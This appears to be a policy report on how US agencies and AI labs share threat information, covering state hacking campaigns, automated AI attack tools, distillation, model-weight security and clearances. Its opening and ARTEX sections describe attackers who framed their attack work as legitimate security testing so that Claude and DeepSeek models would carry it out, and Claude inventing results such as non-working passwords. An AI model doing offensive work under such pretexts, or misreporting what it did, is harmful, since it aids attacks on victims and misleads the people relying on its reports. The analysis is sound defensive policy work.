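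People chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task at a time. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defenses. Claude then examined the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also sometimes made things up, including reporting passwords that did not work.

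This case is close to the power utility example, so the playbook should have applied. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, it determined the extent of the campaign, banned accounts, notified victims where it thought appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. It did not publicly name those authorities or mention the collaborative, so it may have filed an exemplary report with CISA, called the FBI, or gone to an intelligence agency that was already tracking the group.

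Anthropic had probably spoken to officials while the 2015 law still applied, because the law first lapsed at the start of October. Anthropic published its account on November 13, a day after Congress revived the law. For most of the time between those dates, a lab with new evidence would have had to share it without the law's protection.

Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published no technical indicators that other organizations could use to check their own networks. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic shared such indicators privately, though sharing them with an AMBER label would have been normal under the playbook.

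On the four questions, this case shows that a company did bring a serious state threat to the government, but not that commercial security work contributed. Anthropic had helped with the 2023 guidelines, but it also had other reasons to know the right people, since it tested models with CAISI and had worked with the government on nuclear risks. Even without those contacts, a company that had caught foreign spies using its product would surely have found someone in government to tell.

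### Gold Eagle

In 2026 the government built a new route for warnings about software flaws. By then AI models had become very good at finding these flaws, and software maintainers had more reports than they could handle. If ten companies use similar models to check the same free software, they will often find the same flaw and report it ten times, and an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

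The executive order of June 2, 2026, which also covered access to new models, called for a clearinghouse for such flaws, led by the Treasury in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. On July 14, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun to take in and rank flaws. Companies take part voluntarily (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

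Gold Eagle staff check that a reported flaw is real, merge duplicates and tell whoever can fix it. The law firm Wiley's alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says they do this last step through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used for disclosing flaws. CISA said the growing number of flaws found by AI required more tools than VINCE, ExecutiveGov reported. It said Gold Eagle would be an additional place to report them and the agency's older disclosure program would continue.

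Gold Eagle therefore handles only part of the power utility case. The lab could use it to report the flaw in the login software, so that the vendor could repair it for every customer. This adds to what CISA already had for flaws. The lab would still need another route to report the attacker, and at least formally, that is still the playbook's channel.

The program is directly relevant to catastrophic risk. S&P Global (2026), writing for the energy industry, said the program aims to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure faster than adversaries can exploit them, with the help of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned of threats to infrastructure the same day. Two days later, WaterISAC passed the news to water utilities in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The news was relevant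 to them because hackers attacked water and wastewater systems in several states that summer.

Gold Eagle is also the best evidence in these cases that ordinary security work can help with larger dangers. Officials could use VINCE and CISA's disclosure program within weeks, although both were built for everyday software flaws. Gold Eagle also relies on the sharing law, which was written for everyday threats. Industry groups told House leaders in July that, by the administration's own account, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" if the law expired, Federal News Network reported. The help did not come from the 2024 exercises. The White House credits unnamed "industry partners" and does not mention the collaborative.

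It is less certain whether Gold Eagle works. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) asked what software makers and infrastructure owners would promise to do about the flaws it finds. That question is a serious one for a power company, which may be unable to update a control system without shutting down equipment. Mayer Brown also asked how the program would affect the disclosures that already go through CISA. Another law firm, McDonald Hopkins, observed in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the system was not open to the public and that nobody outside knew exactly how it would work. Putting the Treasury in charge may also have weakened CISA's position, since a company with limited time will tend to build a relationship with the department that runs the new program.

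### The warning of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools to attack government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure organizations around the world since at least October. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the tools can automate an attack from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. The FBI listed 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks but did not identify any victims or attackers.

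The warning extended a November 13 alert about one tool, ARTEX. Its developer published it in July as a program for testing network defenses. It turns plain-language goals into technical commands, using whatever AI model the user connects. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI found that some attackers went from choosing a target to controlling important accounts in under three hours. In South Korea, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies kept spreading.

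Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to break into American government systems, according to New York Times reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The systems included the FBI's database of warrants and an unclassified system at the CIA. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it.

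The FBI's information came from several sources. For the November alert, analysts examined ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. The alert also drew on data from Microsoft, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*. The security firm Censys counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Amazon had recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy computers since October 3, and it published its findings on the same day as the FBI, so the two appear to have coordinated. CISA learned of attacks by helping victims. In an alert on November 30, it said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools, including at infrastructure organizations, but gave no number, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes.

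So companies did help the government understand an AI-enabled threat to infrastructure, and one of them, Microsoft, had hosted a CISA exercise on AI two years before. This supports the claim only weakly, because Microsoft has worked with the FBI against criminal hackers for well over a decade and didn't need the exercise to contact the bureau. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's data went through CISA or straight to the FBI. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI told victims to report attacks to its own complaint center or a local field office, so victims who followed this advice would have reported to CISA second, if at all.

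A more basic difficulty is that CISA wrote the playbook for companies willing to work with the US government, and the attackers mostly chose models from companies outside that arrangement. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which produced few objections when attackers described their work as security testing. Attackers had told Claude much the same thing a year earlier, but Anthropic was watching and chose to report the attacks. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private server, no AI company sees the attack. American companies could see part of the activity in this case, because some attackers stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for further attacks.

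Speed is another problem. Anthropic took about ten days to investigate the 2025 campaign. A report that late can help later victims, but not one whose network was compromised in three hours. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour. The FBI now wants organizations to disable stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards.

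Much of CISA's other advice was already familiar in 2023. It told organizations to install updates, require stronger logins, limit what each user can do and divide up their networks. It said that the new tools exploit the same weaknesses faster and against more targets. Ordinary security advice can therefore directly reduce the grave danger of attacks on infrastructure, regardless of the contacts between AI companies and agencies, but it falls well short of stopping a state from stealing model weights. The benefit for infrastructure also depends on thousands of utilities and local governments following the advice, and many have small budgets and old equipment.

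The attacks the FBI described were mostly data thefts, and nobody has publicly tied one to a power cut. But attackers could use the same access for sabotage. When American and allied agencies warned about another Chinese operation in October, CISA's Chris Butera said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were establishing themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing".

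Some researchers think AI needs its own information-sharing system. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a standard format for AI companies to report attacks by agents, and an exchange where model developers and cloud providers could work together to stop those attacks at the source. A standard format would be faster than the playbook's written reports, and an exchange might have helped companies find the stolen keys sooner. The exchange would detect much less of what attackers do with DeepSeek's models unless the companies that host those models also joined.

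## The NSA and the theft of AI models by states

An AI company that reports an attack to CISA can describe only what it saw on its own systems. The NSA spies on foreign governments' communications, so it may learn that a foreign intelligence service has chosen a company as a target before the company notices anything. For a company trying to stop a state from stealing its model weights, a warning from the NSA could be the most valuable benefit of working with the government.

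### A few large partners

The NSA AI Security Center's jobs included working with industry from early on. In April 2024 the center was also planning guidance on model security, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*.

Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, described the partnerships that September in an interview with The Washington Times (2024). The center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years. For AI, Walter wanted "quality over quantity", meaning a few partnerships with the biggest frontier developers. The NSA would tell these companies what it knew about states attacking or misusing AI systems, and the companies could then disrupt the activity at scale. Walter's team also planned to publish joint advisories with the companies.

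Walter would not name the companies, but said the NSA chose them by their effect on national security. OpenAI was an obvious candidate. General Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center as NSA director, joined OpenAI's board after leaving the agency. Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that role. Even so, he could presumably tell OpenAI whom to contact at the agency without a joint guidance document.

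Another NSA official, Jami Wise, gave an example of how the agency uses such partnerships. The NSA knew that hackers were targeting a capability that one of its partners offered. It bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and worked with four companies to limit the threat. The agency could help an AI lab in a similar way. If it learned that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting a flaw in the software on a lab's servers, it could warn the lab and the software's maker, perhaps without revealing how it knew.

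There is no public example of such a warning to an AI company. Walter mostly described plans, and the NSA's main advisory on the copying of AI models, published two years later, listed three government agencies as authors and no companies. The NSA may have given warnings in secret, since it would have good reason to hide what it knew.

These partnerships give only limited support to the claim that commercial security work helps with graver risks, because Walter set them up to deal with hostile states from the start. Commercial work may still have helped indirectly. By 2024 NSA staff had years of practice sharing information with firms that sell security to ordinary businesses, and they could apply that experience to AI companies.

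### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered the agencies to do more of this in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA, through its AI Security Center, 120 days to work with the defense and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships were meant to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation.

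The president suggested that agencies could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, strengthen the security of data centers and run exercises in which people attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. They could also support security research that companies cannot do alone, and give AI companies the kind of technical support that defense contractors already get. RAND thought labs would need much of this help at the highest security levels. Labs can make some improvements themselves, such as buying better login software, but they need the government's help to check job applicants against intelligence files.

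The deadline was in early October. The president did not require the agencies to name their partners, so outsiders may never learn who joined. The order is mild evidence that the 2024 partnerships had not gone far enough, though the White House may only have wanted to involve more agencies.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to speed up the government's use of AI and protect the technology from foreign theft. These two aims can conflict. The president told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policies, one of which is that no vendor should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence. Commercial ties might therefore give a lab access to warnings,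 but a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of a sale could end that access or make it depend on a temporary exception.

### Section 6601

Congress had already given the center a more specific task in the annual defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI from theft by hostile states. Congress had put the center into law a year earlier, as Kraus notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

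The director has to do three things in developing the guidance:

- Identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially the problems that are unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage by a state.
- Identify the parts of the supply chain and the development process that would help a state build its own advanced AI, or let it tamper with someone else's.
- Identify ways to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from a state's cyberattacks.

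The second item could cover much more than weights. A rival might learn more from a lab's training methods than from one finished model, because it could use those methods to build the next one. Sabotage is a separate danger. A state that can alter a lab's training data might plant a hidden fault in a model without stealing its weights.

Under the law, the director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, researchers and other agencies, and may provide them with computing resources. The NSA could therefore write the document without speaking to OpenAI or Anthropic, and either company could decline an invitation.

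The director must publish the guidance but has no deadline, and can publish it at a classified level and choose who receives it. No public version had appeared by early December 2026, almost a year after the law passed. The NSA may have given a classified version to a few companies. If so, the companies that already had staff with security clearances would have benefited most.

The NSA did publish other guidance on AI in 2026. In March it covered risks in the AI supply chain, from training data to hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. That guidance is the closest in subject to what Congress ordered. In May the center published advice on the model context protocol, according to Jamison's *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (2026). Finance, legal and software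 firms widely use this standard to connect AI models to other software.

In the first year of the law, the public guidance was mainly for organizations that use AI, and a lab guarding its weights from China got little from it. Ordinary businesses ask for this advice, and the NSA can write it without revealing secrets. This work may have taken up staff time needed for guidance on defending against states, though there is no direct evidence of this.

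### Who pushed for the law

Representative Darin LaHood introduced an early version in the House in June 2025. According to congress.wiki (2025), LaHood's bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by powerful foreign states and other well-funded attackers. The NSA would have had to study weak spots in data centers and at leading developers, and identify which parts, such as model weights, would do the most harm if stolen. It would also have had to consider when the danger might justify heavy government involvement, and outline a plan for highly secure, government-run AI systems.

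LaHood had catastrophic risks in mind. The bill covered AI that could match or exceed human experts in fields such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies*.

U.S. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* that November. They dropped the plan for government-run AI but kept the focus on the most dangerous systems. Their bill was much more demanding than the law Congress passed a month later.

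| | Young and Kelly's bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Guidance must include ways to protect them | No specific mention |
| Insider threats | Guidance must cover them, including staff vetting | No specific mention |
| AI developers | NSA must engage with them, including through interviews, roundtables and visits | NSA may work with them |
| Secrecy | Detailed unclassified advice, with an optional classified annex; classified material for security briefings | Classified or unclassified, as the director chooses |
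| Deadline | Reports to Congress after 180 and 365 days | None |

If Congress had kept those deadlines, the NSA would have had to give it a progress report in June 2026 and a final report on December 18. The required visits might also have created the sort of relationship the claim depends on, because NSA staff would have met the people who guard the weights and seen how they work.

The Senate bill shows RAND's influence. The senators told the NSA to use the work of any federally funded research center that had studied how to secure AI models from "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors". RAND runs several such centers and had published its study of that problem in May 2024. The senators also wanted the NSA to review the companies' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies", which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for their published policies on catastrophic risks.

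Other researchers and advocates pressed for similar measures. Before the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* called for NSA guidance and for classified threat briefings modeled on a program for infrastructure companies, out of concern that Chinese hackers might come to know more about the labs' unreleased models than American officials did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, listed Section 6601 in its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) as one of the measures most likely to speed up work on AI security. In 2026, after the law had passed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked the White House for stronger protection of weights and better information sharing with companies, according to Digital Watch's *Institute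 for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

Policy research therefore seems to have led to this law. The senators drew on the labs' own safety policies and the subject of RAND's research, the theft of model weights. They did not mention the 2023 joint guidance or the NSA's existing partnerships with AI companies. Companies may have lobbied privately for the law, or against the stricter version. Personal contacts also mattered indirectly, through RAND's interviews with officials and lab staff, but those interviews were part of its research on weight theft.

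### Complaints about distillation

A state that cannot steal a model's weights can still benefit from copying its behavior. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot, OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reported. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account might not have looked suspicious.

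In an April 23 memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Chinese entities of running "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models. According to the memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricked models into revealing proprietary information. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

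Kratsios promised to tell companies who was copying their models and how, help them coordinate, and explore ways to punish those responsible. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander". In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs.

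The day before the memo came out, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require an official assessment of the copying and allow sanctions. The bill would also set up a voluntary, confidential way for companies to report distillation to the government. CISA had published its playbook more than a year earlier, but the bill's supporters evidently did not think the existing channels were enough.

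### What the agencies added

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published much more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

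American labs restrict access from China, so a Chinese company running such a campaign buys access through resellers, known as "transfer stations", or shares premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Its software spreads requests across many accounts and cloud services, removes identifying details and switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Some requests are designed to make the model write out its reasoning, because another model can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. The company checks the replies for signs that the provider is deliberately making them worse, then uses them as training data.

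The agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) notes that Kratsios had accused Moonshot in July of copying Fable. MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax also redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which the agencies took as a sign that MiniMax had prepared in advance.

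The agencies added three companies to those in the February complaints, along with lists of the models that each company copied and an account of the methods. They also judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state had ordered the copying.

Some of the agencies' dates are hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they gave is wrong. The companies' own records support the general accusation, but these discrepancies are a reason not to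 rely on every detail.

The government apparently got some of its information from companies, since the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's replies is harder to trace to a lab, because Anthropic can see who sends requests to Claude but not what Moonshot does with the replies. The agencies may have learned this from intelligence, or analysts may have inferred it from how Kimi behaves. If it came from intelligence, the advisory is the clearest public sign that the NSA told AI companies something they could not have found out alone, although publishing it gave everyone else, including DeepSeek, the same information at the same time.

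### Defenses against copying

The agencies advised labs to look for accounts that run day and night, reach their usage limits as soon as they open, or act in sync with other accounts. A lab that suspects distillation can make its answers less useful as training data. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggested varying the style of answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, or moving customers to a weaker model without telling them.

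Secrecy matters because a copier who notices the change will switch to another account. But the change could also hurt honest customers who use the model heavily, or researchers who are testing it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies wanted labs to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. A lab would first have to distinguish these people from copiers, who have good reason to pose as researchers.

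The agencies also want labs, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, since no single company sees a whole campaign. They did not say who should organize this. The largest American labs have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but its members share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Competitors who exchange lists of suspicious customers can look as if they are agreeing on whom to serve. The 2015 information-sharing law gives companies some antitrust protection when they exchange information about cyber threats. Just Security calls for similar protection that clearly covers distillation.

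### Revenue and the speed of the response

The executive branch published advice on distillation sooner than advice on weight theft. OpenAI and Anthropic made their detailed accusations in February 2026. The White House responded about two months later, and the agencies published their advisory seven months after the accusations. RAND published its study of weight theft in May 2024. Congress ordered guidance 19 months later, and nearly a year after that the NSA had still published nothing written for the labs that train frontier models.

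Lost revenue probably explains part of the difference. A Chinese company that trains a cheap model on Claude's answers can sell it to Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic has a reason to complain in public, with numbers. A company that suspected its weights had been stolen would have a reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would alarm customers and investors and reveal a weakness to other attackers.

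The Trump administration was also concerned about the copying, mainly because of competition with China and much less because someone might use a copied model to build a weapon. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the copying threatened "to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said copying could strip out the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

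But there are other explanations for the speed. Distillation leaves millions of records on a lab's own servers, and the agencies could describe it without revealing much about their sources. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and detailed advice on how to prevent it might help a thief. The NSA could also have been briefing labs about weight theft in secret. And the response to distillation looks much slower if measured from early 2025, when OpenAI first reported it, because the White House then took more than a year to respond.

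Distillation has some bearing on catastrophic risk because a copied model, like stolen weights, may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards or monitoring. Attackers using ARTEX in the autumn of 2026 often chose DeepSeek's models. But a distilled copy usually falls short of the original, and a lab can limit the copying while it is happening, whereas a thief who takes the weights has the whole model immediately.

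### Just below SL3

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, but Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026).

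In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not hold off sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, according to the Free Press Journal. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the level of security needed to stop them. That may well be true, and if so, a state can target the least protected of several labs.

SL3 falls far short of protecting against what a state can do. RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. It recommended several measures for labs to take within a year, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access. More than two years later, by Rosen's account, the two companies had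 still not fully reached SL3.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls and estimates that a lab could put them in place in six to 12 months. On that estimate, a lab that began when the list came out in late August would finish between February and August 2027. RAND adapted the controls from a standard NIST catalog for protecting information systems, so ordinary security practice is useful up to SL3. RAND started the project itself and paid for it partly with philanthropic grants, another sign that policy researchers are doing much of the work on weight theft. But a lab that completed the list would still be prepared mainly for criminals and insiders.

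The next steps would interfere with the labs' daily work. Rosen said the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can see. Researchers who have to ask permission to look at a colleague's experiment will work more slowly, and competitors may not slow down.

Anthropic was already taking unusually disruptive security measures when the December report appeared. According to ynet, a spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers it uses for development. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet noted that the December report contained no evidence that Chinese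 hackers had stolen either company's models.

Anthropic's six-week delay was long for this industry, which suggests that a company will sometimes accept a delay for more security than its customers demand. The stakes of theft rose further in the week of the report. Officials had just warned about discoveries by AI companies that could weaken encryption, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that thieves might steal new code-breaking methods from the labs.

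### The arrest at OpenAI

An employee inside the building can get past many defenses against hackers. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in one of its conference rooms. It reported the device to the FBI, which arrested an engineer at the company on October 9. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* gives details from the criminal complaint. Security footage showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, though he wasn't authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which recorded him checking behind the television.

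OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. The complaint gives no reason why he wanted the recordings, and there is no public evidence that he worked for a foreign state.

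A recording of a meeting might contain the know-how behind a model's weights, though not the weights themselves. Young and Kelly included such "core algorithmic insights" in their definition of technology theft. Limits on how fast data can leave a building would not stop someone from carrying out a recorder in a pocket. Better vetting might help, and it is one of the services the president told the agencies in June to consider offering.

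The arrest came nine days after the discovery, which shows that a lab and the FBI can work together quickly when there is physical evidence of a possible crime. But the case is weak evidence for the value of a partnership, since any company that found a hidden recorder in its offices could have called the FBI.

### The calls for classified briefings

Rosen told the Financial Times that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's cybersecurity expertise. ProtoThema reports that other experts also wanted closer cooperation, because the government has intelligence about what foreign hackers can do. The Cipher Brief had published a similar request more than a year earlier.

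Walter had said in 2024 that the NSA would share what it knew about states that target AI, yet in December 2026 a former White House official who had studied the companies' security was still calling for regular, detailed briefings. The official would have had little reason to do so if the companies were already getting them. The most likely explanation is that the briefings are too rare or too general to be of much use, or that they reach too few people. For example, an agency might tell a lab that China wants its weights, which the lab already knows, but not which of the lab's suppliers the hackers have broken into.

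Rosen may not know everything the companies receive, since they could not tell an outsider about a classified briefing. She may also have wanted more of something that already existed. Her remarks are still better evidence than the announcements of new partnerships, because she described what the companies lacked after those partnerships had begun.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, put more of the responsibility on the companies. She said the labs could do far more and should "frankly be required" to do it, according to the Free Press Journal. A lab can learn from a briefing which attack to expect, but it still has to pay for the defense and accept slower research. It also needs enough employees with security clearances in the jobs that would act on the briefing.

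## Security clearances and the nuclear safeguards partnership

AI labs and their employees cannot get security clearances just by applying. The government first has to want someone at the lab to see classified information, usually because it is buying classified work from the lab. Clearances therefore tend to follow contracts, even for companies that know the agencies well.

### From sponsor to clearance

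Suppose the NSA has a classified report about hackers who have broken into one of a lab's suppliers. The engineer who guards the lab's model weights could act on the report, but neither the engineer nor the lab has a clearance.

The lab normally has to get a facility clearance first. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a company to have a sponsor, either a government agency or another company that already has a clearance, and to need classified information to meet a government requirement. On a defense contract, the customer shows this need by including a form that sets out the security requirements, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*.

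The sponsor sends its request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of these cases for the Pentagon. According to the agency's *Facility Clearance Roadmap*, DCSA staff check that the lab needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. The lab then has 20 days to send its forms and 45 days to request background investigations of its key managers. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider threat program all need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.

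DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and was returning 67% of them as incomplete in December 2025, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. DCSA doesn't publish how long a clearance takes.

The lab can nominate employees who will need access while it is still negotiating the contract. Investigators look into each employee's past, and other officials decide whether to trust that person with secrets. The employee may not see any classified information until both clearances are granted. Even then, the Code of Federal Regulations requires that the employee has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs to know the particular information.

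Access to classified information requires a need to know as well as a clearance. An engineer who got a clearance to install a model on a Pentagon network has no right to read NSA reports about threats to the lab's own servers unless the NSA separately decides to share them. The lab also needs separate approval to store classified documents. Without it, the engineer would have to read the reports in a government office and leave them there.

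### Eight months for Top Secret

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported DCSA's industry averages for first-time clearances in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June.

| Days | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

At both levels, officials took longer to decide a case than to investigate it. Older figures are lower partly because DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, a Top Secret clearance took 227 days and a Secret clearance 156 days two quarters earlier, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The wait has probably grown since then, but by less than the difference between the old and new figures.

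Some official figures are much lower still. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* reported that Top Secret investigations took an average of 57 days, the fastest in over a decade. But that average covers only the investigation, and excludes the slowest 10% of cases. A lab that planned around 57 days would wait about four times that long.

Access to the most closely held intelligence takes longer to get. A Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which includes much of the information from intelligence sources, takes six months to over a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). The institute also warns that the government's standards on past drug use may deter or disqualify people from Silicon Valley. A lab that starts the process after discovering a theft will therefore get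 a decision long after the theft is over.

### Foreign money and foreign staff

The government refuses a facility clearance if a company is under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that access would harm the national interest. Foreign investment does not automatically rule a company out, because officials can accept measures that keep the foreign owner away from classified work, such as a special security agreement. But access to some secrets requires another agency's consent. In a note on its rules, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) lists nuclear weapons data, communications security and compartmented intelligence. These are the secrets a lab would most want for nuclear safeguards or for warnings about foreign spies.

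AI labs need so much capital that they may find it hard to refuse a large investment from a foreign state's fund. A lab could put its classified work in a separate subsidiary, but the government may still require the parent company to hold a clearance at least as high as the subsidiary's.

Staffing is the larger problem, because clearances generally go only to US citizens and AI researchers come from all over the world. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who cannot get a clearance is lower, though surely still much higher than at a typical defense contractor.

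A lab might therefore have one cleared American who hears a warning and a foreign colleague who runs the system it concerns. The American could change the settings but couldn't explain why, and colleagues who don't know the reason may well undo the change. If only the foreign colleague understands the system, the warning may be of little use.

The government can also restrict foreign staff without classifying anything. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

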